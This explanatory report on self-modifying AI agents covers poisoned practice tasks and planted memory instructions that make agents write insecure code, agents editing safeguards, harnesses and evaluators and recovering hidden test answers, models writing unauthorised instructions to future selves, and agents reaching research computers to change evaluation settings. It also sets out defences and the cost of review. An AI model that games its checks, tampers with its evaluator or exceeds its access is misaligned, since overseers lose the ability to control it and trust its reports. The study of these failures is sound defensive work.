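A sceptic could say that the researchers built agents to fail, and this objection is strongest against the test of misleading feedback. The researchers wrote the agent's memories by hand, showed it the success rate of each action and told it that success meant a high satisfaction score. One prompt tells a simulated customer in a sales conversation to give a high score only if the representative lies about the product. Few real companies would have customers who reward lying so consistently, so the 71.8% figure should not be used to estimate how often working agents misbehave.

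The objection applies less to the work of Zhao and colleagues. Their agents gathered their own experience from standard, harmless tasks, using memory systems that other researchers had designed to improve performance. Safety still fell for every model, but attack success rose by at most 16 points in their before-and-after comparisons, while SE-Agent's refusals fell by 45 points. These smaller changes are probably a better guide to how ordinary experience affects an agent, though they also come from benchmarks full of harmful requests that a customer-service agent would seldom receive.

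Evidence from agents in real use is scarce and mixed. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents can read one another's posts and revise their own settings in response. Liu and colleagues monitored agents there and concluded that the interaction may not make them less safe. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) reports that agents became progressively less safe, but those agents were in isolated groups that received no outside correction, so the two results do not directly conflict.

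The closest case at a company happened in training. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that some models had added unauthorised instructions to the summaries they used to continue long tasks, including 27 in one training run of an unreleased model. No researcher had planted these instructions, but the run did not serve customers.

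None of these studies traces a harmful incident in a customer deployment to a change the agent made to itself. Such incidents may be rare, since many companies still review changes or use agents that cannot make lasting ones. They would also be hard to recognise. If the refund agent learned to overpay, the retailer would first see higher satisfaction scores and fewer complaints. Without a record of each change to the agent's memory, it could easily attribute the extra refunds to a month of delivery problems.

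## Corrupted feedback and limits on what an agent may change

Agents can become less safe by accident, but outsiders can also make them less safe deliberately. Agents that learn from their work take in customers' messages and ratings, documents, shared skills and public test sets. Anyone who can influence that material can affect the agent without breaking into it.

A malicious message usually affects only one conversation if the agent never changes, but a self-modifying agent may keep the effect. An attacker only has to influence some of the traces in one batch. If the system turns those traces into an instruction or a tool, every later version inherits it until something removes it. Suppose fraudsters report lost parcels for a month and give the refund agent top ratings whenever it pays without checking the courier's records. If the agent learns to skip the check, it will skip it for everyone,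 even after the fraudsters stop.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in a 1984 lecture. Someone who tampers with a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, can make it insert a hidden fault into other programs and into new copies of itself. Recompiling clean source code then does not remove the fault.

### Corrupted practice tasks

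In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether coding agents that rewrite themselves can carry a fault forward in this way. Their experiments used the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. The attacker controls only the tasks an agent uses to practise and score itself, not its code or model.

The corrupted tasks favoured code that skipped a standard security check, which confirms that a program has reached the real website and not an impostor. The researchers then gave each evolved agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each. None of these tasks needed the insecure code or included a request for it.

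| Agent | Model | Insecure answers after corrupted tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 in both runs |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | Not tested |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 in both runs | 0 in both runs |
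| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 in both runs | Not tested |

The contaminated agents also wrote insecure code when contacting a website was only a minor part of a larger program. They did so in at least 10 of 15 attempts in every test, while the original agents never did.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's original instructions call for general improvements in coding and discourage fixes for particular tasks. In preliminary runs, it never built the kind of tool that the attack relied on, so Roesner and Kohno rewrote one of its internal prompts, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. The result shows how a similar agent with different instructions might fail, but it is not a successful attack on the published system.

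Even the altered version resisted with two of the three models. With gpt-oss-120b, it built an insecure tool in one run but never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, it wrote tools that kept the security check on by default, although the same model gave way completely in the other two harnesses. So an operator can't judge an agent's resistance from its model alone.

Other faults were harder to plant. The researchers first tried five kinds, and only the missing website check looked promising enough to pursue. A hidden backdoor mostly failed. In a later test with a different security check, contaminated agents wrote insecure code in 43 of 48 attempts with the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 with Hyperagents and 15 with SICA.

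The researchers then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other tasks. The next table shows how many of each agent's 30 answers were still insecure.

| Further evolution on | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean versions of the same tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security test set | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to remove this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

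Contamination persisted through clean tasks in all three agents, probably because insecure code works on an honest website, so the clean tasks didn't penalize it. The refund agent's habit of skipping the courier check would survive in the same way, since honest customers would be just as happy without the check. Only the tasks designed for this fault had much effect, and writing them required knowing what the fault was. Even after those tasks, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept a milder version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool alongside a new, secure one.

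Each cell of that table comes from a single continued run, so the study does not measure how often contamination would persist across many agents. The corrupted tasks also made up the whole practice set, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few bad tasks hidden among hundreds of good ones would have the same effect. The attacks provide little evidence about newer models. Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model in late 2025, and when the researchers tried the more recent DeepSeek V4 Pro in Hyperagents, it produced only empty or broken changes.

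### Planted memories

An outsider can also try to influence an agent through its memory. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which read text files of instructions and notes when they work. The researchers planted three harmful instructions in these files, telling the agent to write code that exposes the user's private key, to install a software package with known security holes, or to recommend a particular credit card. The user then made an ordinary request.

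The experiments start with the instruction already in the file. In early attempts, outside content did not easily make an agent overwrite its own memory. But users often copy instruction files from public collections, where someone could plant an instruction.

Each trial below had three sessions, and the agent had an opportunity to follow the instruction in the first and third. The figures are averages over the three instructions, with ten trials of each.

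| Model | Followed the instruction | Instruction still in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Opus 4.7 never exposed the private key, but it left the instruction in the file in all ten trials. When it noticed the credit card rule, it typically warned the user and offered to delete the rule. This is a reasonable way to treat someone else's files, since an agent that deletes whatever looks suspicious could also remove genuine instructions, but it leaves the instruction in place for the next model. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in six of ten first sessions and all ten third sessions. By the third session, its own earlier code contained the harmful lines, which Gadgil and colleagues think made it less suspicious.

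GPT-5.2's low figure only partly reflects caution. The model treated the instruction to install the faulty package as legitimate but did not carry it out, and it sometimes moved the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace.

*MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, separately measures whether the agent encounters an injected instruction, keeps it in memory, and later acts on it. A retailer that counted only bad refunds would miss a planted rule that the refund agent had stored but not yet used.

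Agents that manage their own memory and skills may be more exposed. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* reports a case study in which all 40 malicious items tried on the open-source agent Hermes persisted. Hermes's security scanner blocked only one of the 40 attacks. Both figures can be correct only if the blocked item got in some other way.

### Safeguards inside the editable surface

An operator might respond by adding a safeguard to the harness, such as a warning about suspicious instructions or a second model that reviews changes. There is a general argument against relying on one that the agent can edit:

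1. The system keeps changes that raise the agent's score.
2. A safeguard in the editable surface is text or code, like everything else there.
3. A safeguard sometimes lowers the score, because it blocks or delays actions that would have earned points.
4. A change that weakens the safeguard can therefore raise the score, and the system will keep it.

Suppose the refund agent's identity check turns away 3% of genuine customers because they mistype their details, and these customers all give bad ratings. Removing the check could raise the share of satisfied customers by up to three percentage points, and the fraudsters who then got through would be satisfied too. An agent trying to improve its ratings could therefore remove the check without any wish to escape control. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* calls this problem "optimizer-optimizee collapse", because the safeguard has become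 part of what is being optimised.

The third step does not always hold. If the score includes a heavy penalty for paying a fraudster, removing the identity check lowers the score, so selection keeps the check. An admission test that includes good safety cases has the same effect. The security of an editable safeguard therefore depends on what the score measures, and a score that leaves out fraud does not protect the identity check.

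In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such changes in the published records of real systems. They count an edit as tampering, whatever the agent intended, if it makes results look better without improving the agent or if it breaks a rule, such as one about access or honest record-keeping. Their auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged at least one edit in 73.6% of rounds for Hyperagents, 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 18.3% for AFlow. The highest rate, 84.6%, was for ADAS, which searches for new agent designs.

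Many of these edits survived selection. The best final agents contained an average of 5.2 flagged edits in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some were made in the first ten rounds and were still present after 80 or more. In AFlow, which ran for at most 20 rounds, the average was 0.3.

These rates are uncertain because a model produced them. When the researchers planted edits of known type, Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Many rounds contain several edits, so the highest figures may be well above the true ones. In Hyperagents, 59% of the flagged edits affected evaluation. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents in the main experiments, so some of these edits probably changed the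 agents' checks on themselves.

SICA gives more direct evidence that a reviewer can face the same pressure as the agent. Three model reviewers examine every change the agent proposes. In Roesner and Kohno's runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed the insecure instruction because it raised the score. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent described the instruction as a security problem and proposed narrowing it. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

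The researchers then added a fourth reviewer and told it to reject anything insecure. It approved the first insecure change, partly on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. After that change, half of the agent's answers to ordinary tasks were insecure. In the next round the reviewer objected, and the resulting agent's answers were all secure. A dedicated reviewer may therefore help, but two rounds of one run are weak evidence. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that takes effect whatever the score.

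### Keeping the evaluator, permissions and logs out of reach

Under a rule proposed by Shah and Kathrotia, a harness that can change must never control its own permissions, evaluator or audit logs. The retailer could enforce the refund limit in its payment system, run the evaluator on a separate server, and send the log to storage that accepts new entries but no edits. The refund agent then could not raise its limit, rewrite its score or delete a payment from the record, whatever it wrote in its harness. The argument from selection no longer applies to these three components, because selection can only keep changes that the agent can make.

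Roesner and Kohno's attack did not require any agent to alter an evaluator, because the corrupted tasks themselves served as the evaluator. Preventing the agent from editing those tasks would have left the corruption in place. An operator therefore has to check where test tasks and ratings come from as well as who can edit them.

An agent without access to its evaluator can still find the answers. In preliminary runs of Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 recovered hidden tests and solutions from the saved history of the code it was working on. Roesner and Kohno found the same leak in the Darwin Gödel Machine and closed both leaks before their main experiments. An agent can also tamper with the evidence an evaluator receives. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers that revealed fake tool calls.

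An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. If the refund agent made an undeserved payment of $100 in 5% of its 10,000 monthly conversations, it would cost the retailer $50,000 a month without exceeding its limit.

The barriers may fail. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), agents gained access to the company's research computers in July 2026 and changed evaluation settings.

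### Dividing and limiting authority

Because no single barrier is enough, researchers have proposed several further limits. The evidence for them varies widely.

| Limit | In the refund agent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rights to propose, approve and deploy | The agent drafts a procedure, a supervisor approves it, and another program installs it | Small experiments with model reviewers, with mixed results |
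| Least privilege and expiring permissions | A $140 exception covers one order and ends that day | Specification, with tests of the core software |
| Provenance of learned items | Each note records who supplied and who approved it | Specification |
| Runtime enforcement | The payment system rejects refunds above the limit | A small experiment with coding agents |
| Filters that revise themselves | The filter learns to block new kinds of harmful message | Tests on single, direct requests |
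| Rollback | The retailer restores last month's version | Controlled tests on small programs |

Separating the right to train a model from the right to put it into service would have prevented the unapproved model replacement in Irregular's demonstration, where one coding agent could do both. The separation fails if the approver sees only the agent's own summary and test score, because the agent is then in effect approving its own change.

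Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies this to agents that pass work to one another. If C₁ is the set of actions open to the person who starts the task, and C₂ to Cₙ are the sets granted to each agent along the chain, the last agent may do only what appears in all of them:

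A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

The calculation excludes expired permissions. Suppose a supervisor can look up orders and refund up to $1,000. The supervisor lets the refund agent look up orders and refund up to $100, and the refund agent lets a tracking agent only look up orders. A malicious note in a courier's file might persuade the tracking agent to attempt a refund, but it would fail. Expiry would have stopped the supervisor's exception for one lost parcel from becoming a standing procedure, because the permission to pay $140 would have ended with that case.

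In Tallam's design, a central "reasoning plane" decides whether an action fits the agent's authority and its earlier actions in the session. For example, an agent that has read confidential files might lose permission to send messages outside the company. Four other planes, covering the network, identity, devices and data, carry out the decision. If any of them cannot do its part, the action does not go ahead. The system can allow, refuse, pause, modify, defer or roll back an action, refer it to a person, or narrow the agent's permissions.

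Tallam has built and tested the core of the decision software. It narrowed authority correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision. The arguments for the rest of the architecture are informal, and nobody has yet run the full system against a benchmark with live agents. The system also governs only actions. If an agent learned to pay $90 to everyone who complains, the system would allow it, because each payment is within the agent's authority.

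Self-modification complicates these limits because one agent can become several. An operator may test a new version alongside the old one, keep two successful branches, or merge them later. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that budgets multiply if each successor receives a fresh copy of the original permissions. If the refund agent may pay out $20,000 a month and the retailer runs three versions, the total limit becomes $60,000 without anyone deciding to raise it. Approvals multiply too, so a rule that two agents must agree on a large refund offers little protection if both are copies with the same bad note.

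### Provenance and runtime enforcement

Shah and Kathrotia recommend treating saved memories, learned rules and generated plug-ins as untrusted, and recording the provenance of each, meaning where it came from. The refund agent could then use a customer's message in that customer's case, but could not turn it into a rule for others without a supervisor's approval. The provenance record needs to be separate from the agent's note. The original note about the $140 refund mentioned the supervisor, but the harness dropped that detail when it shortened the text.

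Shah and Kathrotia describe provenance mainly as a means of detection. It helps engineers find every rule that came from a bad source, but it does not prevent a trusted source from being wrong. They contrast this with read-only storage, which blocks edits to evaluators and logs. They also want a rule against privilege escalation, so that no new version can give itself wider access than its parent had.

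Runtime enforcement builds a limit into software that acts while the agent runs, instead of relying on written instructions to the model. Shah and Kathrotia compared the two approaches on software repairs, where their agents sometimes declared a task finished without having changed or tested anything. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, this happened three times initially, six times after one improvement method added a written rule against it, and never after another method added code that blocked the agent from stopping this way.

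Three extra cases out of 20 could easily be chance, so the written rule may have had no effect. The second method also changed how the agent handled long documents, which may have contributed to the result. When the researchers moved the harness to a stronger model, one of the 20 tasks ended without a proper test because the code makes an exception that lets the agent stop on its last permitted turn. The experiment measured unfinished work and did not include deliberate attempts to get past the rule.

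### Defences that revise themselves

Fixed rules can fall behind new attacks, so some researchers let the defence learn as well. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, built a filter that writes its own rules, using the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop from self-adaptive software:

1. The filter compares each incoming message with its stored rules and blocks any match.
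2. If the message passes, the protected model writes a reply.
3. A judge, GPT-4o, reads the message and reply, and blocks the reply if it is harmful.
4. After a block by the judge, another model writes a new rule for the filter, which is either a pattern of words or an example to compare with later messages.

Slater ran 520 harmful requests through the system five times, starting with no rules each time. On average, 0.27% of the requests succeeded, and the system wrote about 240 rules. In a separate test, rules learned from 260 requests blocked 178 of 260 new requests (68.5%).

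The learned rules did little to bring the success rate down to 0.27%. In the separate test, the judge caught 81 of the 82 requests that the rules missed, and Slater acknowledges that the judge alone would keep the success rate low. The rules mainly save time, since the filter takes 11 to 15 milliseconds and the judge takes about a second. The judge provides most of the safety, and the learning loop cannot change it, which fits the case for keeping evaluators where agents cannot change them.

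The learned rules wrongly blocked 4.38% of harmless requests. At that rate, the refund agent would turn away about 438 of every 10,000 honest customers. An attacker might raise this rate by sending messages that lead the system to write overly broad rules, such as one that blocks every mention of a lost parcel. Slater raises this danger but did not test it. New rules take effect automatically once they are in the right format, although operators can switch them off. The retailer could reduce the risk by testing each new rule on past honest complaints before using it.

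The tests also covered only direct requests in a single message to small models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. They did not include long conversations or instructions hidden in documents, which are the main concern for an agent with tools and memory.

### Rollback and irreversible effects

When other limits fail, an operator can restore an earlier version. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on small programs that check whether a user is authorised to do something. Language models started with a correct version of each program and repeatedly edited it to make it more efficient.

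A program can save work by reusing the answers to earlier permission checks. One program that did this passed every test at first. The researchers then added a new way to withdraw permission, which the saved answers did not reflect, so the program kept acting for users who had lost their rights. The original program, which checked every time, still worked.

The system kept an archive of programs and their scores. In 22 of 48 search histories, it kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old score, even though each of those archives contained a correct one. When the researchers reran the tests and updated the scores, the system chose a correct program in all 48. Further tests with new combinations of events still found unsafe behaviour in three of the 48.

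A version that passed earlier tests may therefore no longer be safe to restore. If the retailer has since lowered its refund limit from $100 to $50, the version of the refund agent from last spring will overpay. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend restoring only a version that passes the current tests, and pausing the agent if none does.

They also found that rejecting bad changes can leave an unsafe program running. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed repairs failed. Returning to the original program restored safety in every case, but a rule that keeps the current program when no repair passes would leave the unsafe one running. An admission test therefore also needs a rule for what runs until a repair passes.

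The choice of starting point also affects later repairs. Across 42 failed programs, six rounds of editing the faulty code left 14 unsafe, while editing the original code instead left one. Most of the difference came from one of the three editing models, so a stronger model may benefit less from starting with the original.

In the main study, programs with full testing or tested rollback ended up correct and still cost over 43% less to run than the original, not counting the cost of the tests. But the experiments relied on correct tests and a correct original. The refund agent may have neither, since its first version had no test for lost parcels.

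Suppose the refund agent overpays by $40 on each of 200 lost parcels before anyone notices. By then it has also retrained its model, shared its procedure with other agents and sent some customers' details to a courier without permission. The retailer restores the version from a month earlier.

| What changed during the month | Effect of the rollback |
|---|---|
| The faulty lost-parcel procedure | Removed |
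| Useful notes from the same month | Also removed, unless engineers copy them back |
| The model's weights | Restored if the retailer kept the old file |
| Copies of the procedure in other agents | Still in use until someone withdraws them |
| $8,000 in excess refunds | Still with the customers |
| Customer details sent to the courier | Still with the courier |
| Customers' belief that lost-parcel claims pay well | Unchanged |

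*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* points out that nobody can precisely reverse a single change to a model's weights, so removing it requires reloading an earlier copy of the weights, which discards everything the model has learned since.

The retailer can make more of the agent's actions reversible by delaying them. If it held unusual refunds for a day, it could cancel any still waiting when it found the fault. But disclosing personal details needs a check beforehand, because even a minute's access may be enough for someone to copy them.

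A rollback also doesn't remove the feedback that caused the problem. If the agent learned to skip the courier check from fraudsters' ratings, those ratings are still in the retailer's records. Unless the retailer removes them from the next batch, the restored agent can learn to skip the check again.

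## What review after deployment costs

To check a running agent, an operator has to store traces, run evaluators, replay old cases and pay staff to read what the evaluators flag. If a check must finish before the agent can continue, customers wait longer. Although it doesn't appear on a bill, the operator also loses the benefit of every good change that its tests delay or reject.

### The accounts of the self-healing harness

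Tayebati and colleagues published unusually detailed cost figures for their harness, which tests the rules an agent writes for itself. The figures below cover all 16 pairs of runs.

| | Unmodified agent | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tasks | $177.06 | $211.46 |
| Repairs | None | $92.90 |
| Total | $177.06 | $304.36 |

The harness cost 1.72 times as much as the unmodified agent. Across about 5,400 task attempts, the average cost per attempt rose from 3.3 to 5.6 cents. The accounts do not separately list the cost of the model judges that score each turn or the engineers who run the system, so a company might pay more.

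GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the four models, had the largest relative increase in cost on every set of tasks. On retail customer service, its total rose from $1.08 to $6.16. A retailer that switches to a small model to save money may spend more on repairing the model's behaviour than on running it.

Tayebati and colleagues report that runs took about 1.7 to 7 times as long, although the times they list for each run give ratios from 2.0 to 8.8. The added time varied much less, from 92 to 155 seconds per attempt, mostly because the harness waits for the judges after every turn. With Luna, an average retail conversation took 175 seconds instead of 20. A customer in a live chat would notice that delay, but it would matter little for a coding agent that works overnight.

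### Storage, evaluators and replay

Storage is probably the smallest cost, though few measurements have been published. A retail conversation in the same study used about 54,000 tokens, or roughly 0.2 megabytes of text. At 10,000 conversations a month, the refund agent would produce about 26 gigabytes a year. If storage is priced at 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a year's traces would cost about 50 cents a month, excluding any charge for searching or scoring them.

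Evaluators cost far more because a model judge has to read each trace. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites an estimate that evaluation can take 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on models in production. The choice of judge can change this share greatly. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives prices for PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce 20 research papers. The agent's runs cost about $8,000. Grading them costs $1,320 with a small judge and about $16,600 with a larger one, about twice the cost of the runs.

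Replays are expensive because the agent has to do each task again. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices of $64 to $2,270 for running one agent once through a software benchmark, depending on the model and the benchmark.

The refund agent's tasks are shorter. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of 44 cents per task on an airline customer-service benchmark, and a range of 1 cent to $3.61. The paired test of 480 tasks described earlier needs 960 runs, so checking one change would cost about $420 at the median price, $10 at the lowest and $3,500 at the highest.

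Repeating runs to check an agent's consistency multiplies these costs. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that succeeded in 60% of single runs succeeded eight times in a row on only 25% of tasks. Hugging Face calculates that running the whole $40,000 evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000.

Developers who take testing seriously already spend much of their budget on it. The main experiment in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) used 4,233 runs to evolve harnesses and 2,820 to test them on new tasks. With a limit of $1.50 per run, the tests could have cost up to $4,230.

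A faster model speeds up only part of a replay. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) found that the model's environment, which includes simulated websites and customers, took about 34% of evaluation time on one benchmark and 41% on another. Even a model that answered instantly would make the second evaluation only about 2.4 times as fast.

### Reading what the evaluator flags

Suppose an operator's agents handle 10,000 sessions a day, about 30 times as many as the refund agent, and 10 of those sessions are harmful. The evaluator flags 95% of harmful sessions and 2% of harmless ones:

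0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 209

Fewer than 5% of the flagged sessions are harmful. Reading all the flagged sessions at five minutes each takes over 17 hours, which is more than two people can do in a working day. Reviewers spend nearly two hours reading for every harmful session they find.

The operator can shorten the list by raising the threshold for a flag, but a stricter threshold can also miss more dangerous actions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that answers only yes or no, followed by a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

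The next table applies these rates to the 10,000 sessions. In the last row, the original evaluator runs on only a random fifth of the sessions.

| Evaluator | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Hours of reading | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 | 200 | 17.4 | 4.5% |
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 71.5 | 1.1% |
| Fast filter and slower check | 8.3 | 40 | 4.0 | 17% |
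| Original, on a fifth of sessions | 1.9 | 40 | 3.5 | 4.5% |

Checking only a sample of sessions cuts the reviewers' reading and the number of harmful sessions caught by the same proportion. Adding the slower check to the filter cuts the reading by 94% while missing only one more harmful session a day. An operator short of reviewers should therefore look for a more selective evaluator before turning to sampling, although sampling also reduces the cost of running the evaluator.

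Whether the stricter setting is good enough depends on how bad the harm is. If reviewers cost $30 an hour, reading the original evaluator's flags costs $523 a day, and reading those from the two-step check costs $121. The original evaluator's flags lead reviewers to 1.2 more harmful sessions a day for an extra $402, or about $335 per session. That is well worth paying to catch a leak of customer records, but not a $40 overpayment.

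Anthropic estimated the 17% rate from only 52 dangerous actions. Both real rates are also per action, and a session may contain many actions. If a harmless session has 50 checked actions and errors are independent, the 0.4% rate gives it an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Auto mode can tolerate this because a blocked agent usually tries another approach. A reviewer who had to read every session with a false alarm would have about 1,800 to read a day.

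Reading unflagged sessions at random is a slow way to find out what the evaluator misses. The original evaluator misses one harmful session every two days. Someone who read 100 unflagged sessions a day, which takes over eight hours, would find a missed one about once every 200 days. Running the evaluator on known harmful sessions takes much less time, but it only covers kinds of harm the operator has already thought of.

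### How well people review

Reviewers also miss things, especially when they have a lot to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

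People caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to the automatic check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own code. They were also trying to get other work done, unlike reviewers reading flagged traces. Still, an operator should not assume that a person who clicks "approve" 200 times a day has reviewed every action.

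People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to carry out single actions. This suggests that a supervisor might be more useful approving a proposed refund procedure than approving each refund. The difference does not prove that people review plans better, though, because poor plans may be more common than dangerous actions.

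### Cheaper tests

Running cheap checks first saves money, as in auto mode and the self-healing harness, but it misses failures that score well on those checks. For example, an unauthorised refund can complete the task and make sense to the customer.

Another way to shorten review is to stop a test once its result looks clear. Shi and colleagues trained small programs on earlier agents' runs to predict, after each step, whether a new agent will succeed. Across three benchmarks, 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct, and stopping tests early removed 13% to 26% of the steps. Agents' overall scores changed by only one or two percentage points on average.

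That error is small for a leaderboard but a problem for an admission test. On the software benchmark, the method stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of those correctly. At those rates, a test with 480 tasks would have about eight wrong results for each version, while the comparison in the earlier example depended on just 48 tasks where the two versions differed. Stopping early also hides anything the agent would have done afterwards, such as deleting a file during cleanup, so the method suits tests of ability better than tests of safety.

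Operators can also run fewer tasks. Ndzomga keeps only those that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time, because very easy and very hard tasks do little to distinguish good agents from bad ones. This removed 44% to 70% of tasks. The remaining tasks still ranked agents in nearly the right order, but they predicted the agents' actual scores less well. An operator can use this method to choose between two models but not to check whether a change broke something, because it would discard most of a regression suite, which consists of tasks the agent almost always passes.

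The same problem affects ActiveSaddler, one of the systems that Shah and Kathrotia compare. It focuses its test runs on groups of tasks the agent has not solved and avoids retesting those it has passed, which saves runs but can miss new damage. Dream-RSI, which they also compare, first tries changes in a simulator built from old traces, then runs only the promising ones in a live environment. The simulator could wrongly reject a change whose effects the old traces do not show.

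### Matching review to the risk of an action

Looking up an order needs less review than refunding 200 customers at once. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes Dynamic Tiered AgentRunner, which adjusts the amount of review to the task and runs on a platform for managing chains of shops.

| Tier | Typical task | Review | Share of tasks | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Looking something up | Fixed checks on permissions and scope | 54.7% | 8.4 seconds |
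| Standard | Changing one record | A second model reviews the plan first | 30.4% | 26.1 seconds |
| Full | Changing many records or several brands | Another model also checks the result and can start a repair | 14.9% | 41.7 seconds |

A model sorts the tasks with the help of a risk score:

R = 0.35a + 0.25b + 0.25c + 0.15d

Here a is the type of action (0 for reading, 0.3 for one change, 0.7 for many), b is the number of records affected on a scale from 0 to 1, c is 1 if the task crosses brands or locations, and d is the recent failure rate of similar tasks. If similar refunds fail 10% of the time, a bulk refund across two brands with b at 0.8 scores 0.71, which is above the 0.60 limit for standard review. At the same failure rate, a single refund with b close to 0 scores about 0.12, which is low enough for the light tier, but the system still gives it standard review because it changes a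 record. The published formula sends every change to standard review, including the bulk refund, while the written description reserves full review for such tasks. Anyone copying the design would have to choose between the two.

On 537 real tasks, the tiered system cost 4.1 cents and took 22.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.8 cents and 42.1 seconds when every task got full review. At 10,000 tasks a day, that saves $570 daily. The share of tasks with an unreviewed high-risk action was 0.5% with tiers and 0.6% with full review. Each figure represents about three tasks, which is too few to show that the two approaches are equally safe.

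The light tier provides less protection than the full tier, with a rate of unreviewed high-risk actions of 1.2% compared with zero. The system also puts about 3.4% of tasks in the wrong tier at first, which would be about 340 a day for a system handling 10,000 tasks daily. It can move a task to a stricter tier partway through, but by then a mistaken payment may already have gone out.

Reviewing models also block good work. The model that checks plans raises false alarms in 5% to 8% of cases. If that rate applies to every task it checks, it would raise false alarms on 230 to 360 of the 10,000 daily tasks. Pan and Hou report that the system resolves about 70% of these without involving a person.

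### Reviewing later and changing less often

Reviewing a session after it ends does not keep the customer waiting. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents this way, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. A model reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, rates how serious any problem is, and sends suspicious cases to people.

When review happens after deployment, a bad change can do harm before it is caught. At 10,000 sessions a day, about 208 sessions pass in 30 minutes. If 2% concern lost parcels and a new rule overpays each of those customers by $40, a 30-minute delay costs about $170. With daily review, up to 200 such payments could go out, costing $8,000. Short delays are therefore acceptable for small payments, but not for disclosures of customer records.

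An operator can also reduce testing costs by letting the agent change less often. If the refund agent proposes five changes a week, testing them separately costs about $2,100 at the earlier price, while testing them together costs $420. However, one harmful change can make the whole batch fail. In the self-healing study, a third of the rules that fixed their target did measurable damage elsewhere. At that rate, a batch of five would contain at least one harmful rule 87% of the time, and engineers would have to split the batch and test again to find it. Known faults also stay in the agent until the next batch.

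Waiting costs money even when every change is good. Suppose a change would let the refund agent resolve one more conversation in every 100, saving $5 of staff time each time. With 10,000 conversations a month, a month's delay loses $500, which is more than the test costs. Measurements of this loss are rare. Anthropic reports that company users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than others, which may partly reflect the time they save on approvals. But these users chose auto mode and may have been more productive anyway.

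### Failures caught for the money

In the AgentRunner study, removing the model that reviews plans saved only 0.2 cents per task, and the rate of unreviewed high-risk actions rose from 0.5% to 6.3%. Because this rate counts risky actions that nobody reviewed, it would rise without a reviewer even if every action were harmless. The study does not report how much damage those actions caused, so we can't tell how much safety the 0.2 cents buys.

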